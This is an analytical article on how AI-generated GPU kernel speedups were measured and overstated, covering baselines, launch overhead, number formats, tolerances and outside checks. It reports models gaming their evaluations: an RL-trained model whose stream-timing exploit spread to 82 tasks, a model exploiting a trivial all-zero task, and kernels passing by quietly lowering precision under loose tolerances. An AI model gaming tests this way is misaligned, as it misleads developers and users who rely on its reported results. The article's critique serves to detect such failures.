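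The team timed candidates thoroughly during training. It gave each one its own GPU and measured it for 30 minutes, which allowed tens of thousands of runs or more. It ran the candidate and the program it was compared against in random order, and discarded measurements that varied too much. If a speedup exceeded 3x, a second GPU of the same type had to confirm it to within 10%. Li and colleagues attributed the false speedups that still appeared to "GPU turbulence". These steps reduce random error, but they can't detect a timer that fails to measure the work, because the same error occurs on every run and on both GPUs.

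The rules in the prompt covered only exploits that the team had already seen. The prompt forbids saved results and altered settings, both of which the first version of the paper disclosed, but it has no rule about streams. METR had already found that it could not reliably time programs with several streams, so Li and colleagues' argument that such exploits cannot be anticipated before training is too strong in this case. They call Sakana's work the only comprehensive examination of KernelBench, which suggests that they had overlooked METR's study.

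Reinforcement learning probably worsened the effects of the oversight. A single model learned from its scores on all the tasks, so a trick that worked on one could carry over to others. The prompts also favored high-scoring programs as examples. This would explain how the exploit spread to 82 tasks.

The average speedup was almost ten times the median, so a minority of kernels supplied nearly all of the gain. That was a warning sign, and the team could have read the code of the fastest kernels before publishing. Many of the programs with the exploit would have been easy to spot, because opening a second stream takes an explicit instruction in the code.

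## What were the other generated kernels compared with?

In Sakana's revised February paper, Lange and colleagues report a LayerNorm kernel that runs 7.84 times as fast as PyTorch's eager mode but only 0.69 times as fast as the version that torch.compile produces. LayerNorm rescales each input so that its numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Dividing one speedup by the other cancels out the kernel's own running time and leaves a comparison of the two baselines:

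7.84 / 0.69 ≈ 11.4

So torch.compile makes this task about 11 times faster without any generated kernel. The 7.84x mostly reflects how slow eager mode is at it.

The same division can also test the measurements. Sakana's paper lists speedups for four Level 1 kernels after translation and again after the evolutionary search. The baseline programs did not change, so the ratio between their runtimes should stay about the same.

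| Task | torch.compile's speedup over eager, from the first measurements | From the later measurements |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 12.3x | 11.4x |
| Cosine similarity loss | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 0.98x | 0.97x |
| Cross-entropy loss | 3.7x | 1.0x |

For cross-entropy loss, the ratio between the two baselines' running times changed by a factor of almost four. After the search, the kernel's speedup over eager mode had fallen from 8.97x to 5.16x, while its speedup over torch.compile had risen from 2.45x to 5.17x. The first comparison suggests that the search slowed the kernel down and the second that it doubled the kernel's speed, so at least one of the baselines must have run at a very different speed on the two occasions.

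### How launch overhead distorts short tasks

Each kernel launch adds a few microseconds of overhead, which matters for other short tasks besides the original ReLU task. Tri Dao, one of the creators of FlashAttention, pointed out to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, so this overhead could make up most of the measured time.

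Launch overhead can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If a launch takes 5 microseconds and a better kernel cuts the work from 8 microseconds to 4, the total falls from 13 to 9. The measured speedup is 1.4x, although the work takes half as long.

A comparison with eager mode can also show a large speedup when the computation itself is no faster. For a program with eight light operations, for example, eager mode launches eight kernels, while a generated program that fuses the operations launches one.

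| | 1 microsecond of work per operation | 500 microseconds of work per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Eager mode, eight launches | 48 microseconds | 4,040 microseconds |
| One fused kernel | 13 microseconds | 4,005 microseconds |
| Speedup | 3.7x | 1.01x |

The example leaves out the memory transfers that fusion also avoids, so a real fused kernel would keep more of its speedup on the larger task than the example shows. But the part of the speedup that comes from launching fewer kernels still disappears.

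When the Stanford lab resized the tasks in version 0.1, it aimed for running times of 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100. Besides ReLU, it enlarged a sum over one dimension, which went from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds, and a batched matrix multiplication, which went from 0.104 to 8.47 milliseconds. It also shortened tasks that took more than 15 milliseconds. Sakana had used the original sizes.

Sereda, St. John and colleagues (2025), in *KForge*, measured how much a speedup can depend on task size. The team, at the San Francisco company Gimlet Labs, had GPT-5 write programs for three networks or parts of networks from Level 3. It then ran them on an H100 with different batch sizes. Its running times give these speedups:

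| | Over eager, batch of 8 | Over eager, batch of 64 | Over torch.compile, batch of 8 | Over torch.compile, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNetFire | 2.2x | 2.5x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| MinGPT | 1.6x | 0.94x | 1.3x | 0.74x |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.6x | 0.50x | 1.5x | 0.37x |

Only the SqueezeNetFire program, a building block of an image classifier, kept its lead. The timings for MobileNetV2, a complete image classifier, show why the others lost theirs. Eager mode took 2.79 milliseconds for 8 images and 2.92 for 16, so doubling the work added almost no time. The GPU was probably waiting for kernel launches, so a program with fewer launches could easily be faster. Between 64 and 128 images, eager mode's time roughly doubled, as expected when the GPU is busy.

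Sereda and colleagues write that their MobileNetV2 and MinGPT programs beat both baselines at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. But in their own table, the generated MobileNetV2 program took 5.41 milliseconds at a batch size of 16, nearly twice as long as eager mode.

They also read GPT-5's programs and found that some called torch.compile or used CUDA Graphs. This inflates speedups measured against plain eager mode, as it did for CUDA-L1.

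### Nvidia's attention kernels

Nvidia's blog post *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote kernels for attention, the central operation of the Transformer. Nvidia's engineers claimed that the results were in some cases better than optimized kernels written by skilled engineers. The reference list of *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a paper on kernel generation, dates the post to February 12, 2025, eight days before Sakana's announcement.

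A person wrote the first prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 generated a kernel. A verifier program on an H100 analyzed the kernel and produced the next prompt. After this loop had run for 15 minutes, the engineers had an improved attention kernel.

The text of the post contains no speedups and does not identify the baseline. 17aitech's *DeepSeek R1不编程就能生成GPU内核,比熟练工程师好,惊到了英伟达*, a Chinese account of the experiment, reproduces a chart caption that mentions "flex attention". In FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature for variants of attention, the user writes a short function that adjusts the attention scores, and PyTorch compiles it into a fused kernel. Nvidia's sample prompt includes such a function, so FlexAttention was probably the baseline.

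FlexAttention would be a much stronger baseline than eager mode. But it has to handle many attention variants, while a kernel written for one variant can leave out everything that variant doesn't need. A generated kernel that beats FlexAttention may therefore still be slower than one an engineer has tuned for the same variant.

The sample prompt also included expert help, an instruction to multiply the scores by 1.44269504, the base-2 logarithm of e. This lets a kernel compute powers of 2 instead of powers of e, a standard way to save time on a GPU. The prompt's request for the "complete updated kernel code" suggests that the model was modifying an existing kernel. Nvidia's description of the process as working "without any explicit programming" therefore overstates how much the model did unaided.

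The post does include two exact results, but both measure only correctness. The workflow produced correct kernels for 100% of KernelBench's Level 1 tasks and 96% of its Level 2 tasks. A correct kernel can still be very slow. In Sakana's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct kernels for 86 of the 100 Level 1 tasks when it could learn from its errors, but only 17 were faster than eager mode, and the median speedup was 0.27x.

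NVIDIA's post linked to DeepSeek-R1, so outsiders could try the same model. They could not check the claim about skilled engineers, because the post did not link to the kernels or the verifier.

### Google's production code as a baseline

Google DeepMind chose a harder comparison, measuring its generated kernels against code that Google already used. Its AlphaEvolve system, announced on May 14, 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program and automated tests to score each version. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) includes two kernel results.

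The first was a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The best tile size for such a kernel depends on the shape of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve found a rule that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

The engineers took the matrix shapes from real uses of the kernel. They gave AlphaEvolve half of them for the search and kept the other half for testing, so the search could not fit the new rule to the test cases. The search changed only how the kernel divided the work, not the calculation itself, which left little room for the kind of wrong answer that passed Sakana's test.

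The second result was a speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate GPU code that Google's compiler generates, which engineers rarely change by hand. Google measured the speedup on one configuration of one important model, and human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

An online commenter objected that the original FlashAttention code was probably not the best available for GPUs. The doubt is reasonable because Google published no comparison with the fastest public versions. The result shows an improvement on Google's own code, which may have had more room for improvement than other versions.

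No outsider could rerun either measurement, because the kernels and the models that use them are internal to Google. Google did publish its mathematical results in a notebook that anyone can run. The 23% figure is still more believable than most claims of 2025 because it is modest, specialists had developed the baseline, and Google used the new rule to train its own models, where a false gain would have cost it money.

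Most other announcements of 2025 used PyTorch as the baseline, including the one for the Stanford kernels covered in The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks*. The Stanford kernels' speedups depend mainly on number formats.

### From one kernel to a whole model

A 23% faster kernel shortened training by only 1% because the rest of the training program ran at its old speed. If a kernel takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the new running time, as a fraction of the old one, is

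(1 − f) + f / s

If a kernel takes 10% of a model's running time and becomes twice as fast, the model's total running time falls to 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the original, a saving of 5%.

| Kernel's share of the running time | Saved if the kernel is 2x faster | 10x faster | 100x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |

If a kernel takes 10% of a program's running time, a 2x speedup saves 5% of the total and a 100x speedup saves 9.9%. The kernel's share of the running time usually matters more to a user than whether its speedup is 10x or 100x.

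The formula also gives the kernel's share of Gemini's training time. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time, so it must have taken up about 5% of the training time for Google to save 1%.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published speedups for an attention kernel written by its AI agents, both for the kernel alone and for a model using it. The kernel alone was 84% faster than the one in FlashInfer, a library of kernels that human experts have optimized. When Cursor put it into SGLang, a program for running language models, Llama 3.1 8B produced its first word fragment only 3% faster. If the kernel was also 84% faster in SGLang, the old kernel had taken up between 6% and 7% of the time needed to produce that fragment.

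### Gimlet Labs' kernels for Apple devices

In the second half of 2025, Gimlet Labs reported that language models could speed up PyTorch on Apple computers by an average of 1.87x. *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* describes the company's tests on a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip. Metal is Apple's platform for programming its GPUs, the counterpart of CUDA.

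Eight models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI each had up to five attempts per task. Choosing the fastest result for each task gave a geometric mean speedup of 1.31x over eager mode. The company then gave the models extra material, such as a CUDA version of the kernel or screenshots from Apple's profiler, and again chose the fastest result. That raised the mean to 1.87x across 215 KernelBench tasks, with a median of about 1.35x.

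Like METR, the company counted every failure to beat PyTorch as 1x. This fairly describes the benefit to a user, but it makes noisy timings look like gains. Suppose four generated kernels are exactly as fast as PyTorch, and noise makes each one measure either 0.9x or 1.11x with equal probability. The fastest will measure 1.11x in 15 cases out of 16, and the remaining case counts as 1x. The average gain would be about 10%, although none of the kernels is faster than PyTorch.

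Gimlet Labs acknowledged that its largest speedups, from 10x to 100x, were "likely inflated from noise" because the kernels were so small. Without them, the mean speedup was 1.5x. For their removal to change the mean that much, there must have been roughly 11 to 25 such kernels among the 215. The company had already excluded four tasks with trivial solutions, including one where OpenAI's o3 found that the answer was always zero and reached a speedup of more than 9,000x.

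A PyTorch engineer objected to the announcement in an online discussion. He had run one of the published examples, an attention block with a claimed speedup of 18x, on an older M1 Pro and found almost no difference in running time. He also thought the tolerance was too loose and the inputs too small. He argued that most of the gains came from fusion, so torch.compile was the right baseline. He asked the company to release all its kernels and timing code.

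The company replied that torch.compile did not yet support Apple GPUs and had failed on many of the tasks, but would be "the obvious baseline" once it supported them. The company had included warm-up runs and waited for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer. It agreed that outsiders should be able to check the results and promised to follow up with the kernels and benchmark code.

The published code gives further reason to doubt the 18x. The generated program still calls PyTorch's own attention function. Its new Metal kernel only performs the addition and LayerNorm that come afterward. By the formula above, replacing part of a program can make the whole 18 times faster only if that part took up at least

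1 − 1/18 ≈ 94%

of the running time. Here the input has 16,384 positions, and attention compares each position with every other, or about 268 million pairs for each of its four heads. The addition and LayerNorm handle only about 2 million numbers per input. They cannot plausibly have taken 94% of the time. The program also copies the input into a more regular memory layout before calling PyTorch, which might help a little, but a faulty measurement is the likelier explanation.

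Gimlet Labs credited GPT-5 with a 4.65x speedup on Mamba 2, an alternative to the Transformer, and attributed it mainly to fused kernels. The published program contains several Metal kernels but never runs them. According to comments in the code, it uses PyTorch functions instead "to ensure correctness". If this is the program the company timed, any speedup came from rearranging ordinary PyTorch operations. The original program printed beside it is a simple network of linear layers, not Mamba 2, so the company may have pasted in the wrong code for both.

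Another critic considered eager PyTorch an unfair baseline because nobody should deploy a model that way. Developers can convert a finished model to a format that runs faster on the device. The company answered that people write their prototypes in PyTorch, and that it wanted to produce faster code from those prototypes without extra work. Other participants pointed out that many projects do run PyTorch directly. The 1.87x speedup was therefore relevant to those projects, but it did not show that generated kernels beat other ways of speeding up a model on a Mac.

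Sereda and colleagues later explained in more detail why the torch.compile baseline was missing. On Apple devices, torch.compile failed on about 20% of tasks and performed inconsistently on the rest. That is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but the company could still have published the comparison for the tasks that worked. On Nvidia GPUs, the same team used both baselines. Kernels from its best setup, GPT-5 with profiling data, ran at least 1.5 times as fast as torch.compile on 11% of the full networks in Level 3.

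Gimlet Labs repeated the Apple tests after the Stanford lab released the enlarged tasks, and updated its post on November 20, 2025. The average speedup fell from 1.87x to 1.22x in the body of the post, or 1.24x in its summary. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer, co-founder Natalie Serrino put the gain at 24–25%. The original gain had shrunk by nearly three quarters, although the baseline and type of computer were the same. Larger inputs, which reduce the effect of launch overhead and noise, probably account for much of the drop, but the Stanford lab had also repaired faulty tasks, which may explain some of it. The company kept the old results online and called the new ones the most accurate.

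### How papers in 2026 state their baselines

Some later papers used stricter comparisons. Dong, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBlaster*, timed both eager mode and torch.compile for each task and used the faster one as the baseline. With this rule, Sakana's LayerNorm kernel would count as 0.69x. The authors, at Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley, also compared their system with weaker baselines, and the results differ enormously:

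| Baseline for KernelBlaster | Reported speedup |
|---|---|
| Its own unoptimized CUDA code | up to 100x |
| IREE, another machine learning compiler | 7.9x |
| The faster of eager and torch.compile, Level 2 on an H100 | 2.6x (geometric mean) |
| The faster of eager and torch.compile, Level 1 on an H100 | 1.5x (geometric mean) |

The 100x speedup is a maximum, so it is not directly comparable with the averages. Dong and colleagues attribute it to starting code that lacked basic optimizations. The speedup over IREE is large because IREE ran at only about 0.27x PyTorch's speed.

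Dong and colleagues also list results for Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, with the faster of the two PyTorch modes as the baseline. On an H100, its geometric mean speedup was 1.03x on Level 1 and 1.21x on Level 2. Some of these results may come from Sakana's records and not from a new measurement. The highest Level 1 speedup, 54.40x, is identical to the February figure for the diagonal matrix, even though the language models listed for the system are newer than those it used in February.

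Dong and colleagues also timed the two systems in that comparison differently. For KernelBlaster and its PyTorch baseline, they added up the GPU cycles spent inside kernels, which leaves out the gaps between launches. For Sakana's kernels, they used the released test code, which times the whole program. They acknowledge that this difference may have affected the comparison.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the baseline. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a paper from Nvidia, kept only 59 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, chosen because their operations take up most of the time in current language models. It left out pooling and older image networks. On these 59 tasks, GPT-5-mini's ordinary low-level code reached 0.40x the speed of PyTorch. When the model wrote in a simpler language that a compiler turned into GPU code, the geometric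 mean rose to 1.27x. Using estimates of how much faster the hardware could go raised it to 1.56x.

Other developers now compare their kernels with the software that companies use to run language models. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* reports speedups of 1.8x to 5.2x over the best implementations available in vLLM, a widely used program for this. The generated kernels had an advantage because they were specialized for one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, while vLLM's have to work for many. The speedups are for individual kernels, so the whole model speeds up by less. If a kernel took up 10% of the model's running time, making it 5.2x faster would save about 8% of the total.

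## Did the fast kernels compute in the same precision?

Some of the fast kernels did not use the same precision as their baselines. In May 2025, Stanford researchers published a convolution kernel that was 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's FP32 version, but it did its multiplications in FP16. In December, a team that claimed to beat Nvidia's matrix library reported smaller gains, but these were easier to trust because both sides used 16-bit numbers.

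### Number formats and Tensor Cores

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that holds its digits. A format with fewer exponent bits covers a smaller range, and one with fewer fraction bits rounds more coarsely. The table gives peak speeds for the A100. The FP32 speed comes from slides for Stanford's CS348K course (2026), and the others come from a comparison by the cloud company Nebius.

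| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest number | Peak, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | about 3 × 10^38 | 19.5 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.001 | about 3 × 10^38 | 156 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 65,504 | 312 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | about 3 × 10^38 | 312 |

FP16 and BF16 give up different things. The number 70,000 is too large for FP16 and becomes infinity, while BF16 stores it as 70,144.

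The higher speeds come from Tensor Cores. An A100 has 6,912 ordinary FP32 units, each of which does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. It also has 432 Tensor Cores. In one step, each of these multiplies an 8 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 matrix and adds the result to a running total. That takes 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 multiplications and as many additions. At one step per cycle and 1.4 billion cycles per second, the Tensor Cores reach

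432 × 256 × 2 × 1.4 billion ≈ 310 trillion

operations per second, about 16 times the rate of the ordinary units.

### The format of the running total

Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many products, so a kernel can use one format for the inputs and another for the running total, or accumulator. The A100's Tensor Cores, for example, can take FP16 inputs and add up the products in FP32.

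Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 products, each equal to 1 × 1, one at a time in an FP16 accumulator. FP16 can store both the inputs and the correct answer, 4,096, exactly. But above 2,048, neighboring FP16 numbers are 2 apart. When the accumulator reaches 2,048, adding 1 gives 2,049, which lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050 and rounds back to 2,048. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the final sum is 2,048 instead of 4,096.

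| | FP16 accumulator | FP32 accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| After 2,048 products | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| After 2,049 products | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| After 4,096 products | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The final answer is off by half, although both columns use the same inputs. Real kernels are usually more accurate because a Tensor Core adds several products at a time. If the products were added four at a time, the same sum would stay exact until it reached 8,192.

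PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains that circuits for adding products need many more bits than circuits for multiplying them, because the products must first be aligned by scale. The hardware's size and power use therefore depend strongly on the accumulator's precision, which gives chip designers a reason to reduce it.

### What a loose tolerance accepts

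KernelBench accepts an output if

|new − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

When the reference value is 1, the new kernel's output can be off by up to 0.02 and still pass. Rounding a number near 1 to FP16 or TF32 changes it by at most 0.0005, and rounding to BF16 by at most 0.004. A kernel can therefore convert its inputs to any of these formats and still pass against an FP32 reference on most tasks.

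Stricter tests would often reject a kernel that computes in FP16, because CudaForge's tolerance of 0.0001 and robust-kbench's of 0.00001 are both smaller than a single FP16 rounding error near 1.

### Stanford's fast kernels

Stanford's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* is a blog post by the researchers behind KernelBench. They had set out to generate training data for kernel-writing models, and found that some of the kernels were already close to PyTorch's speed or faster. The post gives these results on an L40S, an Nvidia data center GPU:

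| Operation | Speedup over FP32 PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 4,096 | 1.01x |
| Softmax | 1.12x |
| Convolution (Conv2D) | 1.80x |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 2.90x (1.89x over torch.compile) |
| LayerNorm | 4.84x |

Language models usually improve a kernel by revising it repeatedly, but the researchers thought this produced too few different ideas. In their search, the model described possible optimizations in ordinary language, taking into account the ideas it had already tried, and then wrote several implementations of each. The fastest implementations and a bank of good earlier kernels became the starting points for the next round.

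The researchers ran this search for five rounds on ten Level 1 tasks, using OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They changed the task sizes so that launch overhead was negligible. Most of the best kernels appeared in the fourth or fifth round. The table shows highlights, and the post gives no average over the ten tasks.

### How the convolution kernel overtook PyTorch

The post also traces the convolution kernel step by step. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds.

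| Round | Time in milliseconds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.02 | First CUDA version |
| 1 | 7.54 | Loads through a read-only cache |
| 2 | 3.46 | Conversion to a matrix multiplication on FP16 Tensor Cores |
| 4 | 3.46 | Restart from an existing matrix multiplication kernel |
| 5 | 1.91 | Reuse of index calculations |
| 6 | 1.37 | More reuse of index calculations |
| 10 | 1.07 | Fewer divisions when writing the output |
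| 11 | 1.21 | Removal of a correction for FP16 rounding |
| 12 | 1.01 | Loading during the arithmetic |
| 13 | 0.795 | Wider writes to on-chip memory |

Switching to FP16 Tensor Cores early on more than halved the running time, but the kernel was still far slower than PyTorch and needed four more rounds of ordinary engineering to catch up. For one of these, round 4, the researchers wrote the idea themselves and supplied the matrix multiplication kernel, which their search had generated earlier.

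The correction dropped in round 11 splits each FP32 number into two FP16 numbers. For example, 0.1 becomes about 0.09998 plus a remainder of about 0.00002. Multiplying the parts separately recovers most of the digits lost in rounding to FP16 but takes more multiplications. The model proposed dropping this step "if the resulting accuracy is acceptable", and under KernelBench's tolerance it was. With PyTorch's default initial weights, the outputs of this convolution are mostly smaller than 1. Rounding the inputs to FP16 should shift those outputs by roughly 0.0002, and the test allows a difference of at least 0.01.

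In the final code, the kernel receives FP32 numbers, converts them to FP16, multiplies them on Tensor Cores, adds up the products in FP32 and returns FP32 numbers. A user looking only at the inputs and outputs would not notice the conversion. The code also fills its output with zeros first, so leftover results in memory could not have helped it pass.

It is unclear how much of the 1.8x speedup comes from the number format. The convolution needs about 21 billion operations, so the final kernel performed about 27 trillion per second. Nvidia specifies a peak of 91.6 trillion per second for the L40S's ordinary FP32 units. An FP32 kernel could therefore in principle have been just as fast, and PyTorch's was slow at this unusual shape, which has only three input channels. PyTorch's default settings also allow TF32 in convolutions, though not in matrix multiplications, so the baseline may itself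 have used reduced precision.

### The authors' caveats

The post acknowledges that the benchmark's tolerance allows lower-precision solutions. It also cautions that FP32 is less common in current AI work and "often less optimized on recent hardware", which may partly explain why PyTorch was easier to beat in FP32.

When both sides used FP16, Stanford's matrix multiplication kernel ran at 52% of PyTorch's speed, and its FlashAttention kernel ran at 9%. This format and these operations matter most for language models. Stanford presented both kernels as work in progress and noted that the models could not write working versions of either when KernelBench first appeared.

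### Objections and reruns

Programmers on Hacker News raised the same problem. In a thread that frontpage reproduces, the user ekelsen wrote that nobody had spent time on the FP32 versions of these kernels in years, and called the 0.01 tolerance huge because it let FP16 arithmetic stand in for FP32. Another user, creato, argued that a kernel with FP16 accuracy should be compared with an FP16 baseline and would probably be slower. Stanford's own 52% result suggests that creato was right about matrix multiplication.

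A user called threeducks ran the published matrix multiplication on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1. The mean squared error was about 0.056, which threeducks considered too large for a kernel labeled FP32. This means the outputs, which average 1,024, were typically off by about 0.24. KernelBench's tolerance would allow a difference of about 10.

The size of the error also suggests its cause. Around 1,024, neighboring FP16 numbers are 0.5 or 1 apart, so rounding each correct output to FP16 once would give a mean squared error of about 0.05. Rounding only the inputs would give about 0.00003, and rounding the running total after every 16 products would give about 3. The measured error is consistent with an accurate running total that was converted to FP16 near the end.

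On threeducks's laptop GPU, an RTX 3060, the kernel ran at 0.72 times PyTorch's speed. threeducks suspected that the card lacked fast FP16 hardware, but another user pointed out that cards of that generation have Tensor Cores. The kernel was more likely slow because the search had tuned it for the much larger L40S.

The precision objection does not apply to every kernel. A user who read the code found reduced precision in only a couple of places, such as the matrix multiplication, and described the softmax kernel as entirely standard. The LayerNorm kernel, which had the largest speedup, had a different accuracy problem. FL33TW00D tried to replicate it and found it numerically unstable. The tests missed this because they used only inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

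This kind of instability typically arises when a kernel computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For numbers with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1, that is

100,000,001 − 100,000,000 = 1

Near 100,000,000, neighboring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so both terms in the subtraction round to 100,000,000 and the computed variance is 0. LayerNorm then divides by a number close to zero. When the mean is 0, the subtraction doesn't cause this error and the test passes. FL33TW00D later reported that the researchers had generated a stable replacement.

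A former Nvidia engineer, david-gpu, saw nothing new in the example kernel. The engineer guessed that PyTorch had called cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks, and that cuDNN had picked a poor kernel for this size. That would fit the convolution's slow baseline, but it would also mean the speedup might vanish at other sizes.

### CUDA-L2 and Nvidia's matrix library

*CUDA-L2* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made a more demanding comparison, testing FP16 matrix multiplication kernels for the A100 against cuBLAS and its more configurable version, cuBLASLt. A model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the kernels. The team, DeepReinforce, had published CUDA-L1 five months earlier.

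Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix involves three dimensions and gives an M × N matrix. The team took ten values from 64 to 16,384 for each dimension and produced a separate kernel for each of the 1,000 combinations. It timed the kernels both back to back and with random pauses, as on a server that waits for requests. The gains are arithmetic means.

| Baseline | Gain, back to back | Gain, with pauses | Sizes where CUDA-L2 was faster, back to back |
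|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's matrix multiplication | 22.0% | 28.7% | 902 |
| cuBLAS, better of two memory layouts | 19.2% | 26.0% | 878 |
| cuBLASLt, recommended algorithm | 16.8% | 22.4% | 913 |
| cuBLASLt, fastest of up to 100 algorithms | 11.4% | 15.9% | 793 |

The last row is the best test of the claim, because a careful engineer would also try the available algorithms and keep the fastest. The median gain in that row is 11.2%, almost the same as the mean, so, unlike with CUDA-L1, a few extreme results do not explain the average. A user who picked the faster program for each size would gain 13.2% over cuBLASLt alone.

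Against the strongest baseline, the speedup falls from about 1.4x for the smaller matrix multiplications to about 1.0x for those that need more than 2^38 (about 275 billion) scalar multiplications. Only 63 of the 1,000 size combinations are that large, but they contain about 78% of the arithmetic, so running every size once would take almost as long as with the baseline. Speedups on small multiplications can still matter, for instance when a language model serves only a few users at a time.

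### Precision in CUDA-L2

When CUDA-L2 appeared, a commenter on Hacker News asked whether it compared FP16 kernels with an FP32 program. Another replied that cuBLAS has FP16 functions too. The code in the paper's appendix shows that the cuBLAS and cuBLASLt baselines take FP16 inputs and accumulate in FP16, as CUDA-L2's kernels do.

The comparison with PyTorch may be less even. PyTorch normally accumulates FP16 products in FP32, and Su and colleagues do not mention changing that. On an A100, FP16 and FP32 accumulation have the same peak speed, but an FP16 accumulator needs fewer registers, which leaves room for other optimizations. The effect on the averages was probably small, since the gain over PyTorch is only two percentage points higher than the gain over cuBLAS in its usual layout.

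The team used two correctness tests that suit FP16 better than a fixed tolerance does. The first uses matrices containing only zeros and ones. The running total never decreases, so if the correct answer is below 2,048, FP16 can represent every step exactly and the kernel's result must match the correct answer exactly. The test ignores larger answers. The second requires that the kernel's largest error against an FP32 calculation not exceed the largest disagreement among Nvidia's own kernels. During training, the team also lowered a kernel's score for numerical errors.

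These tests can show that CUDA-L2 is about as accurate as Nvidia's library with FP16 accumulators, but not that FP16 accumulators are accurate enough. Many users would choose FP32 for long sums. According to SourcePulse's *CUDA-L2*, a summary of the code repository, the released kernels supported only 16-bit accumulators, with 32-bit ones planned. A later project description, quoted in dzign's *CUDA-L2*, also lists results with 32-bit accumulation on the A100, H100 and RTX 3090.

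### Fixed sizes and padding

Each CUDA-L2 kernel works for one combination of matrix dimensions. For other sizes, the developers advised users to use the next larger kernel and pad the matrices with zeros, or to request a new kernel on GitHub. A Hacker News commenter objected that padding could be much slower than calling an ordinary library function.

The objection is sound, because a multiplication with all three dimensions equal to 4,100 would need the kernel for 8,192, which does eight times the arithmetic. Su and colleagues write that their sizes already cover the layers of models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Many of those layers fall within the range, but they often don't match one of the exact sizes. Llama 3 8B, for example, has layers 14,336 wide. Padding them to 16,384 adds 14% to the arithmetic, which is more than the average gain over the best cuBLASLt algorithm.

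The same commenter still liked the approach, because specialized code takes little effort to generate and a speedup of a few percent soon justifies that effort in an operation this common.

Padding can also help inside a kernel. For one multiplication with 8,192 rows, the model used tiles of 160 rows, which do not divide 8,192 evenly, and padded the matrix to 8,320 rows. The padding increased the number of rows by 1.6%, but the kernel was 15.2% faster than cuBLASLt. With the conventional tile of 128 rows, the gain was 0.4%, and with 256 rows the kernel was 15.7% slower.

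Other commenters disputed the claim that the model had "discovered" new techniques, since most of the techniques in the paper are standard. Some replied that optimization usually means applying old techniques well. Whether the techniques were new has little bearing on the measured gains.

### When lower precision is fair

Using fewer bits is a legitimate optimization if the application tolerates the error and the baseline is allowed to use the same format. Companies commonly run language models in 16-bit formats, so comparing two BF16 kernels gives them the information they need.

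An FP32 program may run faster in FP16, but PyTorch can make that switch without a generated kernel. Suppose PyTorch takes 8 milliseconds in FP32 and 2 in FP16, and a generated FP16 kernel takes 4. The kernel is 2x faster than the existing program but half as fast as PyTorch in FP16, so the user would do better to switch PyTorch to FP16 and discard the kernel. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they allowed TF32 in the baseline for GPT-5.5's kernels.

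Lower precision is not a fair optimization when the user chose FP32 for its accuracy. Subtracting 1,000.1 from 1,000.3 should give 0.2, but FP16 rounds the two numbers to 1,000 and 1,000.5, so the result is 0.5. Each rounded number would easily pass KernelBench's test, but a later step that depended on the difference would be badly wrong. Scientific simulations and long sums often contain steps like this.

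A fair comparison also requires knowing which number formats a kernel uses, and these can be hard to find in the code, as they were in Stanford's convolution. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had their models write kernels in a compact language where the data type is an explicit setting. Most programs in it are 10 to 20 lines long, so a reviewer can find the format quickly.

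## Which outside checks catch a false speedup, and what do they miss?

No single check catches every false speedup. Rerunning a kernel can repeat the original mistake, testing it on new inputs cannot expose a faulty timer, and comparing a claim with a physical limit rules out only the most extreme speedups. Most checks also require the kernel, which some companies never release.

### Rerunning released code

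The simplest check is to rerun the published kernel and its baseline, preferably on the same model of GPU. Outsiders found the faults in Sakana's 150x kernel and in CUDA-L1 this way.

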